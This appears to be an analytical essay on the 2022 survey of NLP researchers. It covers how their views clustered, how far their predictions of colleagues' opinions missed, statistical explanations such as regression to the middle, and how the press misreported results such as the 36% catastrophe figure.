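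The team turned each answer into a number between −1 (disagree) and 1 (agree) and coded personal characteristics as 0 or 1, which gave 101 numbers for each respondent. The first principal component explained 11.7% of the variation. It would have explained nearly all the variation in opinion if the field had consisted of two camps that disagreed about everything. The next three components explained 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%, and it took 34 components to reach 80%.

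The organisers gave informal names to the first four. They called the first "scaling maximalism", which is a little misleading. The five answers most strongly tied to it are that text-only models could understand language, that multimodal models could too, that carbon isn't a major concern, that the field doesn't focus too much on scale, and that linguistic structure isn't necessary. The statement that scaling would solve practically any important problem isn't among them, perhaps because so few people agreed with it that it did little to distinguish respondents.

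"Concern about fast progress" combines a belief that AGI is important and getting closer with worries about misuse and carbon. "Deep learning pessimism" combines doubts about explainability and interpretability research with the views that most NLP is dubious, that catastrophe is plausible and that the field's future impact won't be good. People who scored high on "jaded empiricism" shared many of those doubts about research but had no objection in principle to predicting psychological characteristics, and they tended to have more than 20 publications. This fourth component may be mostly noise, because with 32 statements and 327 people, the largest component would explain around 4% of the variance by chance even if the answers were unrelated.

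On the first component, worry about carbon emissions goes with doubting that language models understand anything, and on the second it goes with thinking that AGI is coming. Two researchers could therefore agree about emissions and disagree about nearly everything else to do with large models, so dividing people into pro-scale and anti-scale would misclassify one of them.

The 11.7% is still about three times what chance would produce, so attitudes to large models were the nearest thing the field had to a main axis of disagreement. This doesn't show that researchers were split into two camps, because the percentage would look the same if they were spread evenly along the axis or crowded in the middle. Evidence for camps would be a plot of respondents' positions with two peaks and a dip between them.

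### How much personal characteristics mattered

No personal characteristic had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with any answer. The strongest was that people working in industry were less likely to think that private firms have too much influence (−0.25). Women were more likely to want insights from other sciences (0.24), and men to expect good from NLP's future (0.21). People living in the United States were more likely to think that models could understand language, whether text-only or multimodal (0.22 for both).

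Some of these weak correlations come with large differences between groups. On carbon, 78% of women and 51% of men agreed, but the correlation between agreeing and being a woman was only 0.20. Academics and industry researchers also differed widely on companies' influence, but a majority of each group agreed with the statement, so the best guess for any respondent's answer was "agree" regardless of where they worked.

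The organisers charted the correlations between 35 characteristics and 32 statements, or 1,120 pairs. They count a correlation above 0.11 as statistically significant, and about 56 pairs would pass that threshold by chance alone. Some of the differences in the online results are therefore probably due to chance. The ten strongest correlations are more reliable, since all are at least 0.19 and chance alone would produce fewer than one that strong.

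## What researchers thought their colleagues thought

The table compares respondents' predictions for all 32 statements with the actual answers, using figures from the charts that Michael and colleagues published in 2023. The rows run from the views respondents underestimated most to those they overestimated most.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | +29 |
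| Too much focus on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | +23 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 64% | +22 |
| Most NLP research is dubious | 67% | 48% | +19 |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a leading system by 2030 | 61% | 42% | +19 |
| Private firms have too much influence | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is plausible | 73% | 57% | +16 |
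| NLP's impact so far is good | 89% | 73% | +16 |
| NLP's future impact will be good | 87% | 71% | +16 |
| Ethics can be at odds with scientific progress | 74% | 59% | +15 |
| Too much focus on scale | 72% | 58% | +14 |
| Expert-designed inductive biases are necessary | 51% | 37% | +14 |
| Explainable models: research on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | +14 |
| Anonymity is worth restricting preprints | 63% | 51% | +12 |
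| Linguistic structure is necessary | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| NLP winter within 30 years | 62% | 51% | +11 |
| Multimodal models could understand language | 67% | 60% | +7 |
| Interpreting black-box models: research on the wrong track | 42% | 35% | +7 |
| Governments should regulate NLP | 41% | 35% | +6 |
| Language generation: research on the wrong track | 41% | 37% | +4 |
| AGI should be a priority | 58% | 56% | +2 |
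| Text-only models could understand language | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | 59% | 57% | +2 |
| Carbon footprint is a major concern | 60% | 58% | +2 |
| Recent models are steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI catastrophe is plausible | 36% | 37% | −1 |
| Model architectures: research on the wrong track | 37% | 38% | −1 |
| Predicting psychological characteristics is unethical | 48% | 55% | −7 |
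| NLP winter within 10 years | 30% | 38% | −8 |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% | −11 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | −22 |
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | −30 |

The paper gives no overall figure for the size of the gaps, but the gaps in the table average about 12 points, ignoring direction. The gap is 10 points or more on 19 of the 32 statements.

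Respondents were better at judging which views were popular than at judging how popular they were. The correlation between predicted and actual agreement was 0.77, so views that people expected to be common usually were. But the predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%.

As a group, respondents were clearly wrong about which side had the majority on only two statements. They expected just under half of their colleagues to call most NLP research dubious, but two-thirds did. They expected a minority to think that linguistics or cognitive science would inspire a leading system by 2030, but 61% did. On a few other statements, such as one about the ethics of predicting psychological characteristics, the average prediction and the result fall on opposite sides of 50%, but the result is too close to 50% to show which side had the majority.

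Even on scaling, where respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree with scaling maximalism, they correctly expected a majority to disagree. The actual majority was much larger than they expected.

### Guessing towards the middle

Some of these gaps would have appeared even if nobody had held a false belief about the field. Suppose people have no idea how popular a view is and choose evenly among the five ranges. Their predictions then average

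(10 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 5 = 50%

People who have no idea might also tick 40–60% as the safest choice, which gives 50% again. Adding some people who do know the answer moves the average only part of the way towards it. If three in eight respondents had known that 80–100% of their colleagues would complain about benchmarks, and the rest had guessed at random, the average would have been

0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 50 = 65%

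That equals the published prediction, which is 23 points below the true figure. Yet nobody in this imaginary field has a settled belief that benchmarks are more popular than they are, because everyone either knows the answer or doesn't know it.

This tendency is called regression to the middle. The five ranges add to it, because the average guess cannot fall below 10% or rise above 90%, and reaches those limits only if everybody picks the same extreme range. Guesses can also miss by more in one direction than the other. If 88% of people hold a view, a guess can be at most 2 points too high but up to 78 points too low.

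People therefore seem to underestimate common views and overestimate rare ones. The same thing happened in an informal exercise among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. *Survey of 2018 EA Survey* asked them to guess the results of their community's annual survey. Their median guess for the share who called global poverty a top or near-top priority was 45%, but the true figure was 66%. Most also expected many more centrists and right-wingers than there were. Some may have misunderstood the question about priorities, since the real survey let people name several, but guessing towards the middle would produce both errors.

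Michael's team probably strengthened the effect by choosing issues on which people publicly disagreed. One of the organisers, replying to comments on a forum summary called *Survey of NLP Researchers*, wrote that pilot participants had often nudged them towards wordings that seemed controversial or up for debate. If statements are chosen because they *seem* evenly split, people will predict agreement near 50%, whatever the actual level. Across all 32 statements, predicted agreement averaged 50.5%, while actual agreement averaged 57.4%.

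Michael and colleagues noticed that respondents expected most issues to be more controversial than they were. They suggested that either social media amplify controversy or uncertain people guess near 50%. They name linguistic structure and inductive bias as the only issues noticeably more controversial than expected. Research on explainable models also belongs in this group, since respondents expected 36% to condemn it and opinion split evenly.

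### Ignorance or a shared mistake

The average prediction of 47% on scaling could mean that most respondents believed about half of their colleagues were scaling maximalists, which would be a shared false belief about the field. It could also mean that some expected hardly any, others expected nearly all, and many had no idea, in which case researchers would have had no common view of what their colleagues believed.

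If NLP researchers had shared a belief about how many of their colleagues were scaling maximalists, their guesses would have bunched in the 40–60% range. Michael and colleagues report that the variance among the guesses was high, so researchers disagreed about the number, and it is misleading to say that they thought it was half.

Plenty of individuals were still wrong. The correct range was 0–20%, which counts as 10%. Even if everyone who missed it had chosen the highest range, no more than 54% could have been right, because

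0.54 × 10 + 0.46 × 90 ≈ 47%

At least 46% of those who guessed must therefore have chosen too high a range, and the share would be larger with any more realistic spread of guesses. Someone who wrote papers on the assumption that the field had come to favor scaling was mistaken about the field, whether or not colleagues made the same mistake.

The gap on neighbouring sciences was almost as big, at 29 points, but it looks more like a common misperception. Only 11% of people chose the correct range of 80–100%. Random guessing would have put about 20% there, and with around 300 people guessing, it would almost never produce a figure so low. The other 89% guessed too low, averaging about 48%. Many of them may have ticked a middle range out of caution, so this doesn't prove they believed half the field was indifferent to linguistics and the social sciences. But very few people realised how many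 of their colleagues wanted more of this work.

On average, respondents expected 35% support for government regulation, only 6 points below the actual 41%. Many individual guesses were much further off, as 31% of respondents chose the lowest range, which was at least 21 points too low.

The average prediction was within 2 points of the result on whether text-only models could understand language and on whether AGI should be a priority. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community has a good sense that these issues are controversial. That is likely, given the fierce public arguments of 2020 and 2021, but the accurate averages are weak evidence for it. Opinion on both questions was split about evenly, and respondents with no idea of their colleagues' views would also have averaged about 50%.

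### A line through the 32 statements

One way to allow for regression to the middle is to measure how strong it was across the whole survey, and then look for statements where the predictions were off by more than that. If we plot each statement with its actual agreement on the horizontal axis and its predicted agreement on the vertical axis, the straight line that fits the 32 points best (by least squares) is roughly

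predicted = 25 + 0.44 × actual

Perfect predictions would give a line that starts at 0 and has a slope of 1. The slope of 0.44 means that when one view was 10 points more popular than another, respondents expected a difference of only 4.4 points on average.

For the complaint about benchmarks, which 88% accepted, the line gives 25 + 0.44 × 88, or about 64%. Respondents predicted 65%, so their 23-point underestimate is about what one would expect for any statement this popular. For scaling maximalism, which 17% accepted, the line gives 25 + 0.44 × 17, or about 33%. Respondents predicted 47%, which is 14 points higher.

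| Statement, shortened | From the line | Predicted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| NLP's impact so far is good | 64% | 73% | +9 |
| Too much focus on benchmarks | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 61% | 53% | −8 |
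| Linguistic structure is necessary | 47% | 38% | −9 |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a leading system by 2030 | 52% | 42% | −10 |
| Expert-designed inductive biases are necessary | 48% | 37% | −11 |
| Explainable models: research on the wrong track | 47% | 36% | −11 |

In the last column, a positive number means respondents overestimated a view even after the allowance, and a negative number means they underestimated it.

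Across the four statements about scaling and linguistics, respondents thought their colleagues were keener on scale, and less keen on building in expert knowledge, than they actually were. This is the most coherent misperception in the survey. The four statements are less independent than they look, though, because they shared a section and respondents made all four predictions in one table. Someone who had just guessed that most colleagues believed in scaling would naturally give a low estimate for linguistic structure.

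Respondents also underestimated, by 4 to 11 points after the allowance, how many people would say that most work in each of the four research directions was on the wrong track. Perhaps they expected colleagues to be too polite to say so, though colleagues had little reason to be polite in an anonymous survey.

Several of the paper's explanations are unnecessary. To explain why respondents underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimistic voices may be overrepresented in public debate. But the two highest predictions in the survey were 73% and 71%, both above the line, so respondents knew that their colleagues were optimists. The paper also suggests that critics of the ACL's anonymity rules were too prominent in people's minds, but after the allowance only 2 of the 12 points remain.

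The line is fitted to the same 32 statements it is used to judge, so the most unusual statements influence the standard. Scaling, the most extreme case, pulls the left end of the line up towards itself, which makes researchers' prediction for it look less strange. If we fit the line to the other 31 statements, it becomes 21 + 0.50 × actual, the expected prediction for scaling falls to 30%, and the gap between that and what researchers predicted rises from 14 points to 17.

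Statements typically lie about 7 points from the line. The scaling statement lies twice as far away, but one or two of the 32 statements would probably be that far off by chance. Distances of 8 or 9 points are well within the usual scatter, and each agreement rate also has a margin of error of up to 6 points.

A more basic problem is that using the line this way assumes the average amount of shrinkage came from guessing, not false belief. If respondents really believed that their colleagues were divided on nearly everything, perhaps because they mostly heard from those who were arguing, the line would look the same. So the line can identify statements that need their own explanation, but it can't show that respondents had no false beliefs about their colleagues' views on the others.

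### Loud voices and an unusual sample

Michael and colleagues' most frequent explanation is that some people are more vocal than others. Prominent enthusiasts for scaling had large audiences in the spring of 2022. If researchers formed their picture of the field on Twitter, they would have overestimated the number of enthusiasts.

This explanation fits the remaining gaps on scaling well. It can also be tested, because the survey asked about Twitter use. The guesses of the 248 respondents who posted about NLP on Twitter or followed it there could be compared with those of the 69 who did not. With groups of that size and a typical spread of guesses, a difference of about 7 points would stand out from chance. Neither version of the paper reports this comparison. Even a clear difference would not be conclusive, since people who avoid Twitter still talk to colleagues who use it.

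Respondents may instead have predicted the field's views correctly, and the sample may not have represented the field. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility for industry, suggesting that some respondents might have expected more of the others to work at companies.

An unrepresentative sample can explain only a little of the gap on scaling. For the predicted 47% to have been right, the 95% of the target population who didn't answer would have had to agree with scaling maximalism at a rate of about 49%, nearly three times the rate among respondents. Having too few people from industry in the sample can't fully explain the gap on neighbouring sciences either, since even industry respondents agreed at well above the predicted rate.

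An unusual sample could more easily explain the 12-point gap on linguistic structure. About 37% of the rest of the field would need to agree, instead of 50%. But correcting the known imbalances might raise support for linguistic structure and widen the gap. The sample had too many Americans, who were more likely than Europeans to think that text-only models could understand language, and people who thought so were less likely to consider linguistic structure necessary.

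### Camps and vague wording

The organisers trust the gaps more than the percentages, on the grounds that vague or loaded wording should affect answers and predictions equally. Their argument works in one simple case. Suppose that 60% of researchers read "plausible" loosely, and that 90% of them agree with a statement about catastrophe. The other 40% read it strictly, and 10% of them agree. The agreement rate is then

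0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58%

Suppose everyone assumes that colleagues read the word as they do, and correctly judges how many would agree with the statement under that reading. The loose readers predict 90% and the strict readers predict 10%, so the average prediction is 58%, the same as the actual rate of agreement. The gap is zero, although every individual prediction is off by more than 30 points. The real statement on catastrophe had a gap of 1 point.

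The survey results allow a rougher check. The paper mentions complaints about wording or definitions for 11 statements: the ones on dubious research, catastrophe and regulation, the one on psychological characteristics, all three on language understanding, and the four on wrong tracks. If vague wording produced gaps, these statements should have larger ones, but their average gap is about 7 points, compared with about 14 for the other 21. That comparison is skewed because opinion on the vague statements was closer to an even split, where regression to the middle has little effect. After the allowance for the line, the averages are about 6 points for the vague statements and 5 for the rest. Vagueness doesn't seem to have made the gaps noticeably bigger or smaller overall.

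The argument can still fail if respondents treated a statement as a camp's slogan only when predicting others' answers, as they may have done with scaling. In the same survey, 28% rejected the complaint that the field focused too much on scale, and 27% named scaling as the most likely source of the next decade's most influential advances. If respondents were guessing the size of a pro-scale camp defined this way, their prediction of 47% was still nearly 20 points too high. If the camp is defined much more loosely, as everyone who thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, it included 57% of respondents and the prediction was too low. The slogan reading could therefore explain a lot or a little of the gap, depending on who respondents counted as part of the camp.

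The wording could also affect researchers' answers without affecting their predictions. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may choose an answer according to where they think they stand relative to the received wisdom. A researcher with mixed feelings about scaling, who believes that half the field has become obsessed with it, might mark "disagree" as a counterweight, but would have no similar reason to adjust a prediction of how others answered. Overestimating colleagues' enthusiasm would then lower the actual agreement rate and widen the gap between it and the predicted rate.

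A reader commenting on *Survey of NLP Researchers* pointed out that some statements claim that something "will" happen, others that it "is likely", and others that it is "plausible". Any ranking of the 32 gaps therefore compares strong claims with weak ones. Another commenter had also expected to find more scaling maximalists, which is slight evidence that the misperception extended beyond the survey's respondents.

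### Confidence was no guide

Of the respondents, 5% said they were completely confident in their predictions, 32% were fairly confident, 34% somewhat, 13% slightly and 13% not at all. According to the 2022 version of the paper by Michael and colleagues, the completely confident group had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and the slightly confident group had the smallest, 18.5. The completely confident group did worse even though it skipped more predictions (11% against 5%), presumably the ones it found hardest.

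The completely confident group had only about 15 people, and it was the only group whose error differed significantly from the best group's. With five groups there are ten possible comparisons, so one significant difference is weak evidence that confident people predict worse, though the results do give good reason to doubt that they predict better.

It helps to know what a good score would have been. Using the table's figures and the midpoints of the ranges, we can calculate the average error of several imaginary respondents:

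| Way of predicting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Choosing a range at random every time | 29 points |
| The completely confident group | 20.9 points |
| The slightly confident group | 18.5 points |
| Choosing 40–60% every time | 17 points |
| The average prediction of all respondents | 12 points |
| Choosing the correct range every time | 5 points |

If the organisers measured errors in the same way, every confidence group did much better than random guessing but worse than someone who chose the middle range for all 32 statements. So the typical respondent knew something about the field but made predictions that were too extreme. The respondents' combined predictions were more accurate than the typical respondent's because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

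In 2022, a researcher's strong feeling that "everyone in the field thinks X" was a poor guide for deciding how to pitch a paper. The researchers who felt surest of their colleagues' views were no more accurate about them than anyone else.

### Two effects from psychology

Psychologists have studied mistakes about other people's opinions for decades, and two of their terms are often used for results like these.

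Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold the opposite one. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Students saw others drinking cheerfully and assumed they were comfortable with it, without realising that many of them had the same private doubts.

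The false consensus effect is people's tendency to think a view is more common if they hold it themselves. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they had.

The two can occur together. A student who is uneasy about drinking may overestimate how many others enjoy it, yet still give a lower estimate than a student who enjoys it.

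A test for false consensus in the NLP survey would compare the predictions of people who agreed with a statement to the predictions of people who disagreed. The paper reports only the average prediction across everyone, which can't show the effect. The organisers have the individual answers, so they could run the test.

The published averages do allow a partial test for pluralistic ignorance. On scaling, suppose that every one of the 17% who agreed had predicted the highest range. The 83% who disagreed must then have predicted about 38% on average, since

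0.17 × 90 + 0.83 × 38 ≈ 47%

That is the lowest figure the average allows, ignoring small differences in who skipped which question. If some of the 17% had guessed lower, the people who rejected scaling maximalism must have guessed higher. So they thought, on average, that the view was at least twice as common as it was. The same reasoning applies to neighbouring sciences. The 82% who wanted more of this work must have thought, on average, that at most about 62% of their colleagues agreed, even if everyone who disagreed had predicted the lowest range.

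This is a mild form of pluralistic ignorance. A large majority underestimated its own size, but on average it may still have believed that it was a majority. In the classic form, most people think they are outnumbered. The best candidates for that are the statements on dubious research and on a linguistics-inspired system by 2030, where most people agreed but the average prediction was below 50%. But the averages can't prove it. If the 33% who defended NLP research had all predicted the lowest range, the 67% who called it dubious could have predicted 67% on average, exactly the right figure. Such a division is very unlikely, but only the individual answers could rule it out.

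Pluralistic ignorance also involves behaviour, which the survey didn't measure. Students go along with drinking they privately dislike, so others keep believing that most students approve of it. The equivalent in NLP would be researchers who chase benchmark scores because they think their colleagues value them. That would fit the widespread complaints about benchmarks, but researchers also have practical reasons to pursue high scores.

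### The surprisingly popular answer

Comparing answers with predictions can sometimes help to find out which answer is true. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy recommend choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular one.

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, 65% answer yes, and the group's average prediction is that 75% will. People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who know about Harrisburg also expect many others to answer yes, because they understand the mistake. "No" gets 35% when people predicted 25%, so it is surprisingly popular. It is also correct, whereas a majority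 vote would have given the wrong answer.

The "surprisingly popular" method works because people who know the right answer can also predict the mistake others will make, but those others don't foresee the right answer. Michael and colleagues say their survey provides the information the method needs, though they warn readers not to assume that the surprisingly popular answers are true.

On scaling, the method selects the sceptical answer, because respondents predicted that 53% would disagree with scaling maximalism and 83% did. On linguistic structure, respondents split evenly, with 50% agreeing that it will be necessary for some important problem. The prediction was 38%, so agreement is the surprisingly popular answer. The same rule also selects the answer that expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary.

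These verdicts deserve little weight. Regression to the middle makes the majority's answer look surprisingly popular almost automatically, because predictions near 50% nearly always understate it. On the 30 statements that didn't split exactly in half, the rule and a simple majority vote gave different answers on only three: whether research on language generation is on the wrong track, whether research on interpreting black-box models is, and whether governments should regulate NLP. All three are matters of judgement rather than forecasts that events could confirm. On the forecasts about scaling, winters and citations, the rule gave the same answers as a majority vote.

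The method also depends on some people in the group knowing the answer. Nobody in 2022 knew what scaling could achieve by 2100, and the people in industry who did the early work on scaling may not have been in the group. If they weren't, no calculation on the answers of ACL authors could recover anything they alone knew. The progress of language models since 2022, apparently without explicit linguistic structure, counts against the rule's answer to that question but doesn't refute it.

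The method has given modest results on real forecasts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it mostly on questions with known answers, such as state capitals and medical diagnoses. Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi tried it on American football games in 2018. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried it in 2020 on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections, and found that it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when applied to people with proven expertise. Michael and colleagues describe the forecasting evidence from these two studies as positive but more mixed than the evidence on facts.

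In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022), Tom Wilkening, Marcellin Martinie and Piers Howe developed a version that also accounts for how confident people are in their own answers, and it beat the original on 500 problems. The NLP survey's distinction between "agree" and "weakly agree" could serve as a crude measure of that confidence. Trying this would require the individual predictions, as would a test for false consensus.

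## How the results were reported and used, 2022 to 2026

The survey is best known for one finding, that 36% of respondents considered an AI catastrophe plausible. The press reported this in September 2022 from the organisers' paper, and again in April 2023, when other reporters found the results in an annual report from Stanford University.

### An organiser's summary

In August 2022 Bowman summarised the results on an online forum where many readers worry about advanced AI. His post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, quoted eight of the 32 statements. They included all four on AGI and major risks but none on whether language models understand language.

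Bowman copied out each statement in full and gave it a short heading. Several headings were stronger than the statements. He put "AGI could be catastrophic" above statement 3-4, which covers any AI or machine learning system, and "AGI could be revolutionary" above the statement on automation, which doesn't mention AGI. He headed another result "NLP is on a path to AGI", but the 58% reported below it had agreed only that understanding AGI should be a priority. Readers of the post could spot these differences because it included the full wording, which most later readers of the results didn't have.

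One person replied that the results were better news than expected, because they had thought fewer NLP researchers would take AGI seriously. The same reader noticed that under-represented groups were more concerned about catastrophe, and wondered how well AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, were reaching those groups. Another reader complained that "plausible" might mean a chance of 1% or more to some people, and to others only that they would accept the storyline in a film.

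### The first headlines

Headlines described the ACL authors surveyed as a broader group. New Scientist's headline was that a third of scientists working on AI say it could cause global disaster, while The Times reported that a third of scientists fear judgment day from robots.

Felton's (2022) IFLScience article, *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, was more careful than its headline. He explained who qualified for the survey, kept "plausible" in the body, and warned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. He also mentioned that some respondents had found the comparison with nuclear war too extreme. But he described the 36% as believing that AI "could lead to humanity's destruction", which is worse than the nuclear war in the statement. He also swapped the descriptions of two statements when he quoted the organisers on people who were both optimistic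 and worried, but this was harmless because the sentence was about people who agreed with both.

*A third of scientists working on AI* (2022), from the Latin American science forum Foro CILAC, made the boldest claim about the sample. It attributed the belief to more than a third of "the world's scientists who research Artificial Intelligence". It later correctly gave the number of respondents as 327. About 100 of them agreed.

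The Decoder left out the 36% and led with scaling and language understanding, which better reflected the balance of the survey. But it made the results sound gloomier than they were by reporting that 73% saw automation as "potentially problematic for society". The survey statement compared the possible changes to the Industrial Revolution without describing them as good or bad, and 87% of respondents expected NLP to do good in future.

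### Stanford's survey that wasn't

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) brought the results to a much larger audience. The report mostly collects data from elsewhere, but the 2023 edition also had more original data than any earlier one, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the survey for Stanford's own.

Futurism and The Jerusalem Post wrongly attributed the survey to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In Fortune, *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) referred to researchers "surveyed by Stanford" and, at one point, to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", which makes the respondents sound like Stanford employees. On Fox News, *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) correctly attributed the work to researchers from three universities, New York University, the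 University of Washington and Johns Hopkins.

Bove made further mistakes that matter more than the credit:

- He contrasted the 36% with experts who welcomed AI's effects on society. Most of the 36% expected NLP to do good.
- He reported that, according to 57%, research was "moving on from generative A.I." to creating AGI. They had agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it.
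- He named the focus on scaling and benchmarks and the neglect of other fields as experts' "most pressing concerns". Nobody had asked respondents to rank their concerns. These were complaints that many people agreed with, and agreeing takes less conviction than putting something first.

Koberg was one of the few writers to mention that more researchers had disagreed with the catastrophe statement than agreed with it. But she misquoted the statement as beginning "It is possible that", as did IT-Online, a South African news site. Both also printed "a least as bad" for "at least as bad", so they probably copied from a common source.

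Misquoting "plausible" as "possible" makes the 36% less alarming, because agreeing that something is possible commits a person to very little. It also changes what the other 64% rejected. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably disagree with the survey's actual statement, but the misquotation implies that nearly two-thirds of NLP researchers thought such a catastrophe was impossible, which is a far more confident opinion than the one they gave.

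### How "plausibly, this century" became "soon"

The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" in news reports comes from the paper by Michael and colleagues, which gave statement 3-4 the heading "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". The heading leaves out the statement's words "plausible" and "this century". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted most of the heading and added its own verb, writing that 36% "worry" about such a catastrophe.

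The heading for the statement on automation caused more trouble because the organisers had put the word "soon" in it, although the statement allowed until the end of the century. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, was among those that repeated the word. The table shows how the wording of the 73% result changed.

| Wording | Who used it |
|---|---|
| In this century, automation "could plausibly" change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | The statement respondents saw |
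| AI "could soon lead to revolutionary societal change" | The organisers' heading |
| The technology "might soon spark" such change | Bove |
| A large majority "expect AI to soon lead to" it | IEEE Spectrum |
| AI "is leading to revolutionary changes in society" | The Jerusalem Post |

A respondent who thought automation might transform society in the 2080s agreed with the first row and would have rejected the last.

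Bourget and Chalmers had foreseen this problem when they chose bare labels for their philosophy questions. The NLP team wrote its questions as full sentences, but this didn't prevent the problem because people quoted the headings instead. Michael and colleagues warned in a caption in the 2022 paper that respondents had not seen the headings. They kept both headings in the 2023 version, after the coverage had shown how people used them, and the captions of its results charts don't repeat the warning.

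### 327 people or 480, and 36% or 37%

Although 480 people completed the survey, the published percentages describe only the 327 in the target population. Many people who quote the results get this wrong, including Bowman, one of the organisers. He wrote that "36% of another sample of 480 researchers" supported the catastrophe statement, in a passage quoted on Bausch's weblog (Bausch, 2023).

That would be about 173 people, but the real number was between 94 and 118. The percentage for all 480 could also be different, because the other 153 didn't have two recent ACL papers and may have thought differently. If half of them had agreed, the overall percentage would have been about 40%.

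The Decoder also mixed up the two groups when it reported that the 480 participants were about 5% of the people who qualified. The 5% refers to the 327 participants who did qualify. If all 480 had qualified, they would have been 7.6%.

At least one reference article on AI safety gives 37% as the share who "agreed or weakly agreed" with the catastrophe statement, but 37% was the average *prediction* of how many would agree. The organisers' charts print the average prediction above the actual result beside each statement, so it is easy to copy the wrong number. On this statement, the mistake is smaller than the margin of error, but the same mistake on scaling maximalism would turn 17% support into 47%.

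### Uses in research and argument

Researchers have mostly cited the survey as evidence that a question is open. Mitchell and Krakauer's review of the debate over understanding used the 51% to 49% split on statement 4-1 to show how divided the field was. They quoted the statement in full and explained that it was about whether a language model could ever understand language in principle, which many summaries missed. Although they gave the number of respondents as 480, their conclusion still holds because it doesn't depend on a precise percentage.

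The survey has also served as a model for other work, such as the questionnaire on intelligence that Højer and colleagues gave to researchers in several fields.

The riskiest use of the survey is as a measure of what AI experts in general believe. The respondents came from only one part of AI research. According to IEEE Spectrum, Stanford's institute presented the survey as a way to find out what AI experts think about AI research. Ray Perrault, who helped lead the AI Index, called the results interesting because the respondents were "mostly people who know what they are talking about". His description is fair for statements about language models. But the catastrophe statement also depends on how governments and armies would use AI, and publishing papers on translation or parsing does not give researchers special knowledge of that.

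One of the most accurate accounts of the 36% figure came from an advocate, David Wood of London Futurists, a discussion group. His February 2023 blog post, *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2, 2023), quotes the statement in full, gives the number of respondents as 327, and explains that the 36% includes people who only weakly agreed. Wood's one mistake was to describe the qualifying papers as journal articles, when most ACL papers appear at conferences.

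He wanted to persuade readers to work urgently on AI safety, and he divided the reactions he had seen into denial, sabotage, trust and "hustle", which he favoured. He needed a probability for his argument, and the survey does not give one, so he asked readers to suppose, "for the sake of the argument", a one in ten chance of a global catastrophe by 2038. Readers who remember both numbers from the post might still think he derived this probability from the survey figure.

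### What a second survey could ask

Michael discussed how the team prepared the survey and which results surprised people in "The NLP Community Metasurvey", a May 2023 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic. He has since moved into industry. According to his biography on the episode's page, he works on AI safety at Meta and previously led a safety and alignment research lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

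That spring, Perrault told IEEE Spectrum that the numbers were about a year old and that it would be interesting to see updated ones, given what had happened with large language models. The organisers also raised the question of newer figures in their 2023 paper.

Respondents in 2022 were guessing at opinions that nobody had counted, but respondents to a repeat survey could have read the first results. Someone who knew that 17% of the field had believed in scaling maximalism would probably guess better, even without knowing anything more about their colleagues. A smaller gap between predicted and actual opinions might therefore show only that people had read about the first survey. Asking about new statements would avoid this problem, but then the answers couldn't be compared with those of 2022.

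Wood suggested a Delphi survey instead, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, and between rounds the members read one another's reasons and can change their answers. He wanted to know why people agreed or disagreed with the catastrophe statement, and how sound their reasons were. The 2022 survey collected reasons only from people who chose to fill in the comment boxes. A Delphi survey would be better at explaining the 36%, but worse at measuring opinion in the field, because the panel's members would have influenced one another.

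The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined that kind of discussion with predictions about peers. It ran from June to October 2022, beginning just as the NLP survey was ending. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the probability of various disasters, argued with one another for months, and predicted what other participants would say.

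The organisers asked participants to predict each other's answers because they could check those predictions at once and reward the accurate ones. Nobody can reward a good forecast about the year 2100 in time for it to matter. Respondents to the NLP survey received no reward for predicting well.

At the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of argument had hardly changed either group's estimates. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, as the false consensus effect predicts.
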